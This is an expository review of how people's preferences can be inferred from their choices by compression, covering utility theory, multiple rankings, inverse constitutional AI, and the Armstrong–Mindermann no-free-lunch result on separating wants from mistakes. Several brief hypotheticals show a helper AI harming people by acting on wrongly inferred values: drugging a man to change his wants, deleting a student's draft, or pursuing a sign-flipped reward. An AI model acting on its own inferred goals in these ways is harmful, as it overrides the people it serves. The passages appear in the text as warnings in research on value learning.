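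The defenders replied that utility functions can model any agent a computer can simulate. This is true, and it also means that if some other program predicts a person's behaviour, the shortest equivalent utility function is at most slightly longer. The observer can build one by adding a short instruction to the program, "give 1 to the action this program predicts and 0 to the rest". But then all the predictions come from the original program, and the utility function adds nothing to them. The critic was right that this universality is a weakness, because a form that can describe any behaviour doesn't make any behaviour more likely than another.

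A better defence is that particular families of utility functions are efficient codes. Kalai (2003), in *Learnability and rationality of choice*, proved that choices based on a ranking of *N* options can be learned from a number of examples proportional to *N*. No class of choice rules that treats all the options alike has a data requirement that grows more slowly. This only partly supports the defence, because a rule that uses facts about the options, such as their attributes, doesn't have to treat them alike and can be much shorter.

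The critic also objected that people have conflicting goals, and Salant studied a case of this. Suppose someone ranks the 1,000 films in three ways, by plot, acting and music, and picks whichever of two films is better by at least two of the criteria. Her choices can form cycles, and when they do, no utility function over films fits them without ties. But the three rankings take only about 25,600 bits, and the VC dimension is between 2,994 and about 25,600. Predicting her choices approximately still takes only a number of observed choices proportional to the number of films. Conflict therefore makes her choices harder to compress, though far from impossible, and the best description of them is three utility functions with a rule for combining them.

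If the observer knows that someone follows a single ranking, they can predict all her choices exactly from 999 well-chosen answers, each comparing a film with the next one down. With three criteria, the observer may in the worst case need all 499,500 answers, because some other combination of criteria could fit the rest and reverse any single missing answer. If the observer could see how she ranks the films on each criterion separately, 2,997 answers would be enough. So a model of how someone decides, which Yudkowsky assumed in his original question, can greatly reduce the number of answers needed to learn her choices.

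Data on real choices modestly support the critic. In tests by De Peuter and colleagues, models that allow for the effects of the menu slightly shortened the record of new choices, but they added to a utility function rather than replacing it.

### The complexity of human values

Yudkowsky makes a different objection in *Complexity of value*. He argues that if an AI had to do the right things without learning anything more from people, its utility function would need to contain a large amount of data. An AI with simple goals, or goals specified in a small amount of code, would not behave acceptably.

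A counting argument suggests that evolution and upbringing are unlikely to have given people goals with a very short description. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than themselves, because there aren't enough short descriptions, so such goals are rare among all possible goals. But evolution doesn't pick goals at random, and many natural processes produce regular results, which weakens the argument. Another reply is that people can care only about things they can think about, which limits how complex their values can be. People can think about so much, though, that this limit still allows very complex values.

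Yudkowsky and the optimist can both be right, because they mean different things by compression. The optimist wants a function shorter than the record of choices. Yudkowsky denies that the function is short in absolute terms, so a function of a billion bits could satisfy them both. His claim is also consistent with a short program that learns from people, as long as the observer counts the data the program takes in toward its length.

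However, if the function is that long, one person's choices may not be enough to learn it. At 0.16 bits saved per choice, it takes about 6.3 billion choices between two options to save as many bits as a billion-bit function contains. Someone who made one choice every second for 80 years would make only 2.5 billion. The observer would have to get most of the function from elsewhere, for example from what many people have in common or from what they write about their values.

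### Compressing behaviour and compressing preferences

The length of a description of someone's behaviour can differ from the length of a description of her goals. A prisoner has so few options that his day may follow a one-page timetable whatever he cares about. A chess player's goal of winning takes a few lines to define, but a list of her moves in every possible position would be too long to store. To derive the moves from the goal, the observer also needs a planner, which for a human player includes her habits and blind spots. An observer who assumes a standard planner leaves it out of the bit count, just as the count for the 160-bit function left out the attributes.

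LessWrong's *Complexity of value* makes a similar distinction between human values, which it says can't be compressed, and human choices, many of which can be because simple rules such as the desire to survive account for them. It also warns that losing even a small part of the rules could be disastrous, as in a future that has everything people value except novelty, where everyone relives a single best experience forever. It compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% similar.

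Minimizing two-part description length can lead to this kind of omission. Suppose an observer has 10,000 of a person's choices, and her liking for novelty affects only 20 of them. Without a term for novelty, the function predicts those 20 no better than a coin toss, so recording them takes 20 bits. A term that predicted them perfectly would save those 20 bits but take 50 to write. The shorter description leaves the term out and predicts her ordinary week almost as well. A helper who used that function to plan the rest of her life might give her the same evening every day.

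The term would shorten the total description once the record contained more than 50 such choices. The observer may never see them in everyday life, since few people ever have to choose between a varied future and one perfect evening repeated forever, and would therefore have to ask people what they would choose.

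## Methods for compressing inferred preferences

An observer who wants a short description of someone's preferences must first choose its form. The most restrictive common form is a formula with a few adjustable numbers.

### Formulas with few parameters

Economists often describe a person's attitude to risk with a single number. In expected utility theory, they might set the utility of a prize of z pounds to z to the power θ, where a lower θ means more caution. If θ is 0.5, a 50% chance of £100 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as £25 for certain. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, uses more numbers. It measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point and accounts for how people distort probabilities. With θ at 0.5, someone should pay only 1p for a 1% chance of £100, but she would pay 25p if she treated the 1%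 as 5%.

To find out how much a formula loses, the observer needs to know how well any formula could do. People give different answers to the same question, so nobody can predict their answers perfectly from the question alone. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be excellent for predicting whether a share price will rise, but terrible for predicting the movement of the Earth. They define a theory's completeness as

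(error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of a naive rule − lowest possible error).

For lotteries, the naive rule might be that people value each lottery at its average payout. A lookup table provides an estimate of the lowest possible error. It predicts that a new person will give the average of other people's answers to the same lottery. If the naive rule has an error of 100, the theory 62 and the table 60, the theory reduces the error by 38 and the table by 40, so the theory is 38/40, or 95%, complete.

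Fudenberg and colleagues found that cumulative prospect theory was 95% complete at predicting the guaranteed amount of money people considered as good as a lottery. Its mean squared error of 67.38 would have been hard to interpret without the table for comparison. Their best model of how people imitate random sequences, such as coin tosses, was only 24% complete. A better theory using the same inputs could therefore improve the second result a lot, but the first only slightly.

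*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists similar results for other laboratory problems. Economic models were nearly complete for lotteries with three outcomes, for choices between bets on two or three equally likely states, and for average rates of cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A neural network could add little in these cases, because the lookup table already estimates the best any method can do with the same inputs. But the table needs many answers to each question, so it would not work for a shopper who never sees the same prices twice.

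Completeness also depends on the inputs. If the observer knows only a lottery's prizes and odds, all differences between people count as noise, so a theory can be 95% complete and still predict poorly what a particular person wants.

A theory might also be complete only because it can fit anything. To check this, *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* fits each theory to made-up behaviour. The researcher draws random patterns from a set chosen in advance, measures how far the theory's best fit is from each one, and divides the average distance by the naive rule's average distance. The result is the theory's restrictiveness, which is 0 if the theory fits every pattern and close to 1 if its parameters hardly improve the fit. A theory that removed 95% of the naive rule's avoidable error on real answers, but only 30% on made-up ones, would have a completeness of 0.95 and a restrictiveness of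 0.7. Economists make the same kind of comparison when they test random choosers for GARP.

Both measures score a theory at its best-fitting parameter values. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) considers theories that also specify how likely each parameter value is, and scores them on all the predictions those values produce. A theory that fits well at one parameter value and badly at most others then gets a lower score.

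### Combining fit and flexibility

The more complete of two theories is often the less restrictive, and neither completeness nor restrictiveness determines which theory the observer should prefer. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, combines fit and flexibility by measuring both as description length. For each data set the experiment could have produced, he finds the highest probability the theory can give it under any parameter values. The theory's flexibility is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities.

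For example, only 6 of the 24 possible patterns of choice between an apple, an orange and a pear fit a ranking without ties. If the theory is that people follow such a ranking, each of the 6 has a probability of 1 under the ranking it fits. Cueva treats choices that fit no ranking as random guesses, so the other 18 patterns get a probability of 1/24 each. The 24 probabilities add up to 6.75, which has a base-2 logarithm of 2.75. Recording the choices of a person who follows a ranking therefore takes 2.75 bits with the theory and 4.58 bits without it. For anyone else, it takes 7.34 bits with the theory, which is the sum of those two figures before rounding. The theory therefore shortens the record of a group only if more than 60% of its members follow a ranking.

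An older measure, Reinhard Selten's predictive success, subtracts the share of patterns that a theory allows from the share of people who fit it. If half the group followed a ranking, the theory would get a respectable-looking score of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, but it would make the record 10% longer. Cueva reanalysed an experiment on the Prisoner's Dilemma and found that the best of the theories that only listed permitted patterns had positive predictive success but lengthened the record. Only the random utility versions of the theories shortened it.

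Many economists instead penalise a theory for its number of parameters, which can be misleading. Cueva compares two-parameter forms of expected utility theory and Menahem Yaari's dual theory, in which people value money at face value but distort probabilities. In expected utility theory, both parameters affect how sharply the utility function bends, so they partly duplicate each other. In the dual theory, one parameter changes the shape of the distortion and the other its height, which lets the theory fit many more patterns. For an experiment with 50 lotteries, Cueva's flexibility penalty is 2.7 bits for expected utility and 7.4 bits for the dual theory. He therefore prefers the dual theory only if the answers are about 25 times as probable under it as under expected utility.

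He then simulated noisy answers from people who followed expected utility theory. Two standard criteria that count parameters picked the right theory 48% of the time. Testing each theory on answers held back from the fitting picked it 68% of the time, and description length picked it 99% of the time. The simulated answers came from one of the two theories being compared, but real answers may come from neither. With real data, description length tended to favour simpler formulas than the standard criteria did. For example, it favoured hyperbolic discounting over a more flexible formula that fitted slightly better.

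### Several rankings instead of one

Some people pursue different aims on different occasions, so no single ranking fits all their choices. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) lets the observer use several rankings. A set of rankings fits if every option the person chose ranks highest on its menu in at least one of them. If a diner switches to steak when the restaurant also serves frog legs, the diner's choices need two rankings, one for menus with frog legs and one for menus without.

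Two rankings are enough for any choices between three fruits. Suppose someone doesn't take the pear when all three are available. The observer can use the rankings "apple, pear, orange" and "orange, pear, apple". If she takes an apple or an orange, that fruit is first in one of the rankings. If she takes the pear, the apple or the orange must be missing, and the ranking that starts with the missing fruit puts the pear next. In the same way, *N* options never need more than *N* − 1 rankings. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, as *N* grows, almost every possible pattern of choice needs all *N* − 1. So if two rankings fit someone's choices from every menu drawn from 50 options, the observer has found a real regularity.

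However, counting rankings leaves out the information needed to record when each one applies. Any ranking of 1,000 films and its exact reverse together fit every possible set of answers about pairs of films. But the observer needs one bit per answer to record which ranking the person was using, so the description is no shorter than a plain record of the answers. For the diner, one sentence about frog legs is enough to specify which ranking applies. Kalai and colleagues accept that their measure is crude in this respect, and that the explanation of the diner is appealing partly because the switching rule is simple.

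The number of rankings needed can also be high when the person follows a simple rule. Suppose someone always orders the second-cheapest wine on the list. With *N* wines, the observer needs log₂ *N* rankings, rounded up. For four wines, numbered from the cheapest, the rankings 2, 1, 4, 3 and 3, 4, 1, 2 together fit all her choices, but neither resembles anything she wants. For a voter who always picks the middle candidate from left to right, the observer needs even more rankings, over 40 for 100 candidates.

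Other models combine several utility functions in each choice instead of using only one. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies a broad class of these models and finds that, under an additional assumption about scale, five utility functions for each "mistake" are generally enough to fit any behaviour, so long as the observer doesn't limit the number of functions in advance.

### Trading rankings against errors

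Real data also contain mistakes, and an observer who insists on fitting every choice will turn some of them into extra rankings. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, finds a compromise by minimising

number of rankings + λ × number of unexplained choices.

The observer adds a ranking only if it explains at least 1/λ choices that the others don't. If λ is very small, the observer keeps a single ranking and treats the choices it doesn't explain as errors. If λ is above 1, the observer keeps adding rankings until they explain every choice, as in the method of Kalai and colleagues.

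In Liang's main example, diners order from ten main courses. They prefer the dishes at one end of a list when the menu includes frog legs and those at the other end when it doesn't, and they sometimes make mistakes. The best single ranking explains 47% of their choices, two rankings explain 93%, and a third adds only 3 percentage points. It takes six rankings to explain almost all the choices. The sharp drop in improvement after the second ranking suggests that the diners have two real rankings and some noise.

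Liang also applied the method to data that Ian Crawford and Krishna Pendakur had collected on the milk purchases of 500 Danish households. One ranking left about 179 households unexplained, and a second reduced that to 79. The third, fourth and fifth explained another 53, 18 and 8. If 5% of households make an error, the observer should expect about 25 errors and can require each ranking to explain at least 25 households. The first three rankings pass this test, and the last two are more likely to be noise.

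Liang proves that a suitable λ recovers the true number of rankings with near certainty as the data grow, but only if the rankings lead to different choices often enough and errors are rare. With five rankings, the probability of error can't be above roughly 10%. The observer usually doesn't know the error rate, but can check how much λ can change before the answer changes, and can reject an answer that would require an implausibly low error rate.

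Finding the number of rankings doesn't identify the rankings themselves. Suppose a shopper sometimes follows "apple, orange, pear" and sometimes "orange, apple, pear". The observer could replace the second with "orange, pear, apple" and still fit all her choices, although she never prefers a pear to an apple. Liang shows that no set of three or more rankings is identified, even without errors. She suggests penalising the number of different choices that the rankings allow. This would penalise the false ranking for allowing the shopper to choose a pear over an apple. If the observer also records the context of each choice, such as the type of financial decision, the rankings may be recoverable.

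Surana (2025), in *How different are we?*, compresses the preferences of a population by grouping people with similar rankings. She measures the distance between two people as the share of pairs of options that they rank in opposite orders. Their purchases only put limits on this share. For an average pair among 171 single Americans, the limits were 4% and 64%. She sorted these people into 29 groups in which any two members could have the same ranking, then treated each group's data as if it came from one person.

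Compared with 29 groups based on age, these groups gave much narrower predictions of how people would divide their potential income between leisure and goods. Most of the predicted ranges were less than 20 percentage points wide, while most of the age-based ones were over 80. The narrower ranges missed the actual division more often, though usually not by much. Surana could also tell for 80% of people whether they were better or worse off in 2011 than in 2007, compared with 60% using the age groups. But the narrower ranges aren't evidence that the groups are right, because pooling data from people who could share a ranking narrows the range whether or not they actually share one.

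### Compressing judgements into written principles

Rankings and formulas are awkward for judgements about text, because each response is new and has no obvious list of attributes. In constitutional AI, a developer gives a language model a list of written principles, called a constitution, and the model uses them to judge responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from people's judgements to the principles. Their aim is to choose a constitution c that maximises

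agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with |c| ≤ n,

where p_o is the original set of judgements, p_M(c) is the set that language model M produces when it has the constitution, and n is the maximum number of principles. Agreement is the percentage of judgements that match.

Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Show a language model pairs of responses along with people's judgements, and ask it for principles that would explain each judgement, such as "select the more polite output".
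2. Group principles with similar meanings.
3. Keep one principle from each group at random.
4. Ask a language model which response each principle favours in each comparison, if the principle applies at all, and compare its answers with the original judgements.
5. Discard principles that rarely apply or don't help, and keep the n with the most correct answers minus incorrect ones.

Testing and filtering matter most. When the researchers left out the last two steps, performance fell on every data set they tried.

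On ordinary human judgements from a data set called AlpacaEval, OpenAI's GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one. The model already shared most of the annotators' preferences, so its accuracy doesn't show that the principles captured them. The researchers therefore reversed all the judgements. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed judgements by default, but with 66% when it had a constitution that the algorithm had derived from 65 other comparisons. (Simply reversing GPT-4o's default answers would have matched about 73%, but an observer would have had to know that people's preferences were the opposite of the model's.)

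The principles can also reveal unwanted biases in the data. In AlpacaEval, a principle favouring numbered lists applied to 12% of comparisons and matched people's choices in 73% of those. Findeis and colleagues warn that the annotators may not have had such a principle in mind, and that different constitutions may explain the same data equally well. They call a constitution a "lossy" compression because it can't reproduce every judgement.

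A constitution may take more bits than the judgements it summarises. A plain record of 65 judgements takes 65 bits, while the principle "select the more polite output" takes 232 bits at 8 bits per character. A good text compressor would shorten the principle considerably, but a few principles could still take more space than the judgements. The limit n applies only to the number of principles, not to their length or the size of the language model needed to interpret them. The advantage of a constitution is that people can read it and apply it to new text.

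### Why a list does not settle conflicts

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, re-examined the method using three sets of judgements and six language models. They kept each constitution fixed and varied how a language model applied it. In one version, the model read the whole constitution and chose between two responses. In another, it applied each principle separately, and the response with the most votes won. On average, the two versions agreed on only 73.4% of new comparisons.

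Suppose the constitution says to prefer correct, brief and polite answers. One answer is brief and polite but wrong, and the other is correct but long and rude. A majority vote picks the wrong answer by two principles to one. A rule that follows the most reliable principle first might pick the correct one. A language model given the whole list can pick either answer, depending on how heavily it weights correctness, because the list includes no weights. The model can also apply criteria that the list omits.

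The language model judge matched 64.5% of people's judgements on new comparisons, and the majority vote matched 60.7%. Each comparison has only two possible answers, so exactly one method was right whenever they disagreed. This was the judge in about 15 of every 100 comparisons and the vote in about 11. The judge's own way of resolving conflicts therefore helped a little overall, but it also overturned many correct votes.

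At 64.5% accuracy, the judge's predictions save about 0.06 bits per judgement. Clifford and colleagues used 30 principles in each constitution. If each principle took only 50 bits to encode, it would take about 24,000 judgements to save as many bits as one constitution uses, even without counting the bits needed to encode the language model.

What each principle means also depends on the model interpreting it. When two language models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured only about 73% of the time. A single model gave the same answer about 80% of the time when asked again, so random variation explains much but not all of the disagreement between models.

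Clifford and colleagues tried to improve the principles by discarding weak ones early and rewriting borderline ones, using examples where they had worked or failed. Agreement between the judge and the majority vote rose to 78.4%. The vote now matched 64.6% of people's judgements, compared with 65.5% for the judge. Clearer principles had replaced some of what the judge had been adding, with almost no loss of accuracy, and anyone can check how a majority vote produced its result.

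A decision tree checks one principle at a time, and each result determines which principle it checks next. In testing, a single tree did slightly worse than the majority vote. Trees are an inefficient way to count votes, since a tree that exactly reproduces a majority vote over 29 principles needs at least 16,384 endpoints.

### Weighted, low-rank and sparse features

Another way to settle conflicts is to give each principle a weight. If correctness has a weight of 3, and brevity and politeness have weights of 1 each, the correct answer beats the brief, polite one by 3 to 2. Under the logit formula, people should prefer the correct answer 73% of the time. Findeis and colleagues mention a 2024 model by Go and others that scores text on 13 fixed features and estimates their weights by regression. They suggest that weights would be a promising addition to their own method.

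Low-rank models estimate the features as well as the weights. Each response gets a score on a few shared features, and each user gets a weight for each feature. With 1,000 users and 1,000 responses, storing a separate utility for every user-response pair would take a million numbers. Ten features reduce this to 10,000 feature scores and 10,000 weights. The model loses any taste that isn't a combination of the ten features, and the developer can measure the loss by counting the extra bits needed to encode new judgements.

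The estimated features may not correspond to anything people care about. Suppose a user's utility for a joke is 3 × funniness + 1 × brevity. The developer could replace these features with their sum and their difference, weighted 2 and 1. Every joke would get the same utility as before, so the developer could not tell from any number of judgements which pair is right.

Favouring a sparse model, one in which most weights are zero, can sometimes break this tie. A user who cares only about funniness needs one weight with the original features, but two with the sum and the difference. If most users care about only one of the two original features, those features give the sparser description. Shehab and colleagues made a related assumption when they looked for rewards built from few features. The assumption fails if people's tastes are mixtures. A penalty on extra features can also remove one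 that rarely matters but matters a great deal when it does, such as the person's liking for novelty.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Rajiv Movva and others applied sparsity to judgements of text using sparse autoencoders, neural networks that learn to describe each input with a few active features from a large set. Clifford and colleagues describe this as an alternative to having a language model propose the principles. A person or a language model still has to put the features into words, and if a language model then applies those words to new responses, the results may again depend on which model is used.

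## Separating preferences from mistakes

A man smokes twenty cigarettes a day and says he wants to stop. Several accounts fit everything he does equally well. Most people would conclude that he cares more about his health than about smoking but keeps giving in to cravings. He could also be a rational agent who likes smoking and talks about stopping to keep his family happy. He could have no preferences, and both smoke and complain about it out of habit. Or he could hate smoking but always mistakenly choose the option that is worst by his own standards.

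Any of these accounts is enough to predict when the smoker will next light up, but a helper has to choose between them. If he likes smoking, the helper should buy him cigarettes. If he has no preferences, nothing the helper does matters to him. If he always errs, the helper should take away whatever he chooses, including his cigarettes and his dinner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a similar smoker and warn that a model may predict his choices well without identifying what he values.

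### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function R, which is what he wants, and a planner p, which turns R into his policy π and includes his biases and mistakes. A pair fits if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows how the environment works and knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations he will never meet. Watching him for longer can't help, because the observer can already predict everything he does.

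The library-goer's rewards were ambiguous too, but the observer could learn more about them by seeing what she did when the road flooded. Here the observer already knows what the man would do in every flood, but the ambiguity remains. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the policy.

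This is a "no free lunch" theorem, meaning no method can learn anything here without assumptions. Suppose there are four possible policies and four candidate reward functions. A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 planners. For each reward function, exactly 64 of these planners assign it the policy the observer sees. If the observer initially treated all planners as equally likely, seeing the policy doesn't change the probability of any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

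The helper can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously either. Suppose the helper must either take the man's cigarettes away or leave them, and each outcome has a reward between −1 and 1. The helper's regret is the difference between the best reward available and the one the man gets, so it can be as high as 2. The helper can lower the worst expected regret to 1 by tossing a coin, but no lower. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that extends this to sequences of actions. It shows that whatever the helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret.

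The policy also covers what the man would do after seeing an advertisement or taking a drug. If an advertisement makes him smoke more, he is still rational under one pair but has a new liking for cigarettes, while under another his wants are unchanged and the advertisement has overridden his planner. Suppose his life scores 60 out of 100 by his present wants. A drug would make him want only to sit still, and his life would then score 100 by his new wants and 58 by his old ones. A helper who gives the new wants even a 10% chance of counting as his own will administer the drug, because its expected score is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 58 = 62.2, which is more than 60.

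### Short descriptions of the wrong preferences

Learners usually get around results like this by preferring simple explanations. This preference ruled out the function that copied the shopper's receipts, but it can't rule out a reward function that contains a short program for the whole policy, because that function is hardly longer than the program itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the length of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, and describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

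| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing and acts by habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He likes everything he does and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does and always errs |

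They prove that all three are nearly as short as any pair can be:

1. Take the shortest pair that fits. Running its planner on its reward function produces the policy, so a program for the policy needs only the program for this pair and an instruction to run one part on the other.
2. Each pair in the table needs only the program for the policy and a few more instructions, such as "give 1 if the action matches the policy and 0 otherwise".
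3. Each pair in the table is therefore longer than the shortest pair by at most the length of these added instructions.

If the shortest pair takes a billion bits and each set of instructions takes 100, the pairs in the table take at most 1,000,000,200 bits.

The proof assumes a language in which the added instructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any reasonable language meets this condition, since finding the highest reward takes only a simple loop, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition. They admit that the result fails in some languages, such as one that encodes the correct pair as a single 0.

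Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't weaken the habit account, which takes about as long to run as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the same holds for the other two accounts if the planner can read the reward function's code. Limiting only the reward function's length favours the habit account, whose reward is zero everywhere, while limiting only the planner's length favours the other two. An observer could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally long, which would exclude all three. But a mixture might still pass, such as an account in which a man acts by habit on weekdays and likes everything he does at weekends.

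### Flipping the signs

For any pair of utility function and planner that fits the behaviour, the observer can make another by reversing both. Suppose the correct account assigns the man a utility of 10 for good health and 3 for a cigarette, with a planner that seeks the highest total but gives in to cravings. The reversed account assigns −10 for good health and −3 for a cigarette, with a planner that seeks the lowest total but otherwise works the same way. Both accounts produce the same behaviour. In a program, the change may only require replacing "highest" with "lowest" and adding a minus sign.

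Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any pair, including the one people would endorse, differs in length from its reversal by at most a constant, again in a reasonable language. A helper who acted on the reversed pair would try to make the man ill.

A constant can still matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, a 20-bit difference favours the shorter one by about a million to one. But the observer's language determines which explanation is shorter. An observer whose language has a short word for "highest" and a long one for "lowest" has already assumed that people pursue what they want. That assumption is sensible, but the observer did not learn it from the man's behaviour.

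### Whether the right account is longer

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pair people would endorse is longer than the degenerate pairs, and they give three arguments for this. If they are right, an observer who searched for the shortest pair would not find the one people would endorse.

Their first argument is that people's biases are very detailed. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to specify the size of this bias for every product and person. They also argue that the account contains information that the policy doesn't, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in Allais's gambles, people gave different answers,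 and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences without finding one.

These arguments show that the correct pair is complicated, but the conjecture holds only if the pair is more complicated than the shortest program for the policy. If the man's brain pursues goals in a biased way, that program may already have to describe the goals and the biases. Extra information also need not make a description longer. A program that prints a million digits of pi is far shorter than the digits, even though it contains a method for calculating pi and the digits do not. But the brain may have many interacting parts, none of which corresponds to a reward function. The shortest program would then describe those parts, and separating them into wants and mistakes would take further instructions.

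Perfect compression of behaviour would therefore not identify a person's preferences. An observer with the shortest program for what the man does would still have to decide which parts of it a helper should serve and which it should correct. The habit account and the reversed account add almost nothing to the program's length, whether or not the conjecture is true.

### Goal inference with unlimited data

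The AI researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in 2015 without using planners or complexity. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including her answers to every possible question. The observer could therefore look up what the smoker says about stopping. The task was to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it assumes unlimited data and computing power, but he thought it was still wide open.

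He argues that to do better than a doctor, a machine needs a model of her mistakes, so that it can identify which parts of her behaviour to discard. A machine that only predicts her, even perfectly, can only do what she would have done. Machine learning researchers usually prefer the model that predicts more accurately, but the table already lets the observer predict perfectly. Accuracy can't show whether the model of her mistakes is right, because the predictions are the same however the observer separates her aims from her errors.

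Christiano accepts that simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that the question of what a "perfect" human would do has a good answer. Asking what the brain optimises would probably lead to something like reproductive success, which is not what the observer was looking for. His argument is less conclusive than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the problem he describes may have a solution, but it doesn't depend on any measure of simplicity.

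People often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions, not learned from behaviour alone, about what others want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would be sufficient to separate preferences from mistakes.

### Treating mistakes as random

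The simplest such assumption is that mistakes are random. Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, note that existing methods may find only a trivial utility function when none fits all of someone's choices. They instead treat inconsistent choices as random deviations from a true utility function. One of their two algorithms learns from a whole batch of choices, and the other adapts as new choices arrive, which suits a person whose preferences change. In their tests, both moved towards the true function after very few observations.

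Assuming that errors are random rules out the reversed account, because a person who errs at random still picks the better option more often than not. This assumption gives the wrong answer for the smoker. If he takes a cigarette nine times out of ten, the method counts the refusal as the mistake, and a logit model estimates the utility of smoking to be 2.2 higher than that of refusing. More data would only increase the observer's confidence in this conclusion.

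### Modelling particular biases

Evans and colleagues instead build specific mistakes into the model. One is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where a larger *k* means more impatience. Suppose a woman is six minutes' walk from a vegetarian café and would pass a doughnut shop after four minutes. A meal at the café is worth 10, a doughnut is worth 6, *k* is 1 and each step is a minute. At the start, the meal is worth 10/7 = 1.43 to her and the doughnut 6/5 = 1.2, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the meal 10/3 = 3.33, so she goes in.

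Evans and colleagues call an agent "naive" if it fails to foresee this change of mind. A "sophisticated" agent foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. In their main example, the naive agent walks past the turning for a nearer, identical doughnut shop, which makes no sense if it knew about that shop and wanted a doughnut all along. Either detour is evidence of how the agent plans. The observer starts with a range of possible utilities, beliefs, discount rates and levels of noise, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which combinations best explain the route.

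In one test, an agent chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, taking the longer route that time. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. A model that included it gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. Both figures are close to an even split, and the judges' figure had a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the experiment shows at most that many people make this kind of inference. It doesn't show that the inference is correct, because the agents were drawings on a grid and the benchmark was human opinion.

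The same behaviour also had other explanations. When Evans and colleagues did not tell the judges what the agent knew, the judges more often explained the visit to the second doughnut shop by ignorance of the nearer one or a preference for the second than by temptation. The model also ranked both explanations above temptation.

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She underestimated the work, as people often do. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and a machine acting on this conclusion might delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

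Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that any list of biases depends on what psychologists currently know. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* proves that even an observer who knows how such agents discount future rewards generally cannot infer their reward function from behaviour well enough to determine which policy would be best for them.

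### Learning the planner

If nobody can list every bias, an observer might learn the planner from data. The theorem rules this out when the observer knows nothing about the rewards, so Shah and colleagues let the observer watch some tasks where the rewards are known. Someone playing chess for money presumably wants to win, so her losing moves show how she errs. The observer can then apply this knowledge to tasks where her aims are unknown.

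Shah and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of agent on 14 × 14 grids, each with rewards on seven squares. Some agents planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, or over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of the twelve also acted with random noise. The researchers trained a neural network on 7,000 examples with known rewards to predict an agent's policy from the map and rewards. They then inferred the rewards on 1,000 further grids by adjusting them until the network's policy matched the agent's.

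In a second method, the observer knew none of the rewards. The network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, and then the observer adjusted the network and the rewards together, on the assumption that the agents were close to optimal. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn if it used the inferred rewards:

| What the observer assumes | Average share of the maximum reward |
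|---|---|
| Some rewards are known | 89.5% |
| The agent is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| The agent is optimal apart from standard noise | 79.7% |
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Nothing about the planner or the rewards | 2.6% |

The last row is close to an experimental version of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. This method had no known rewards and no near-optimal starting point, so it could fit the behaviour with any combination of network and rewards. It predicted behaviour best, matching 72.4% of a perfect planner's actions on new grids compared with 62.0% for the method with known rewards, but it learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted.

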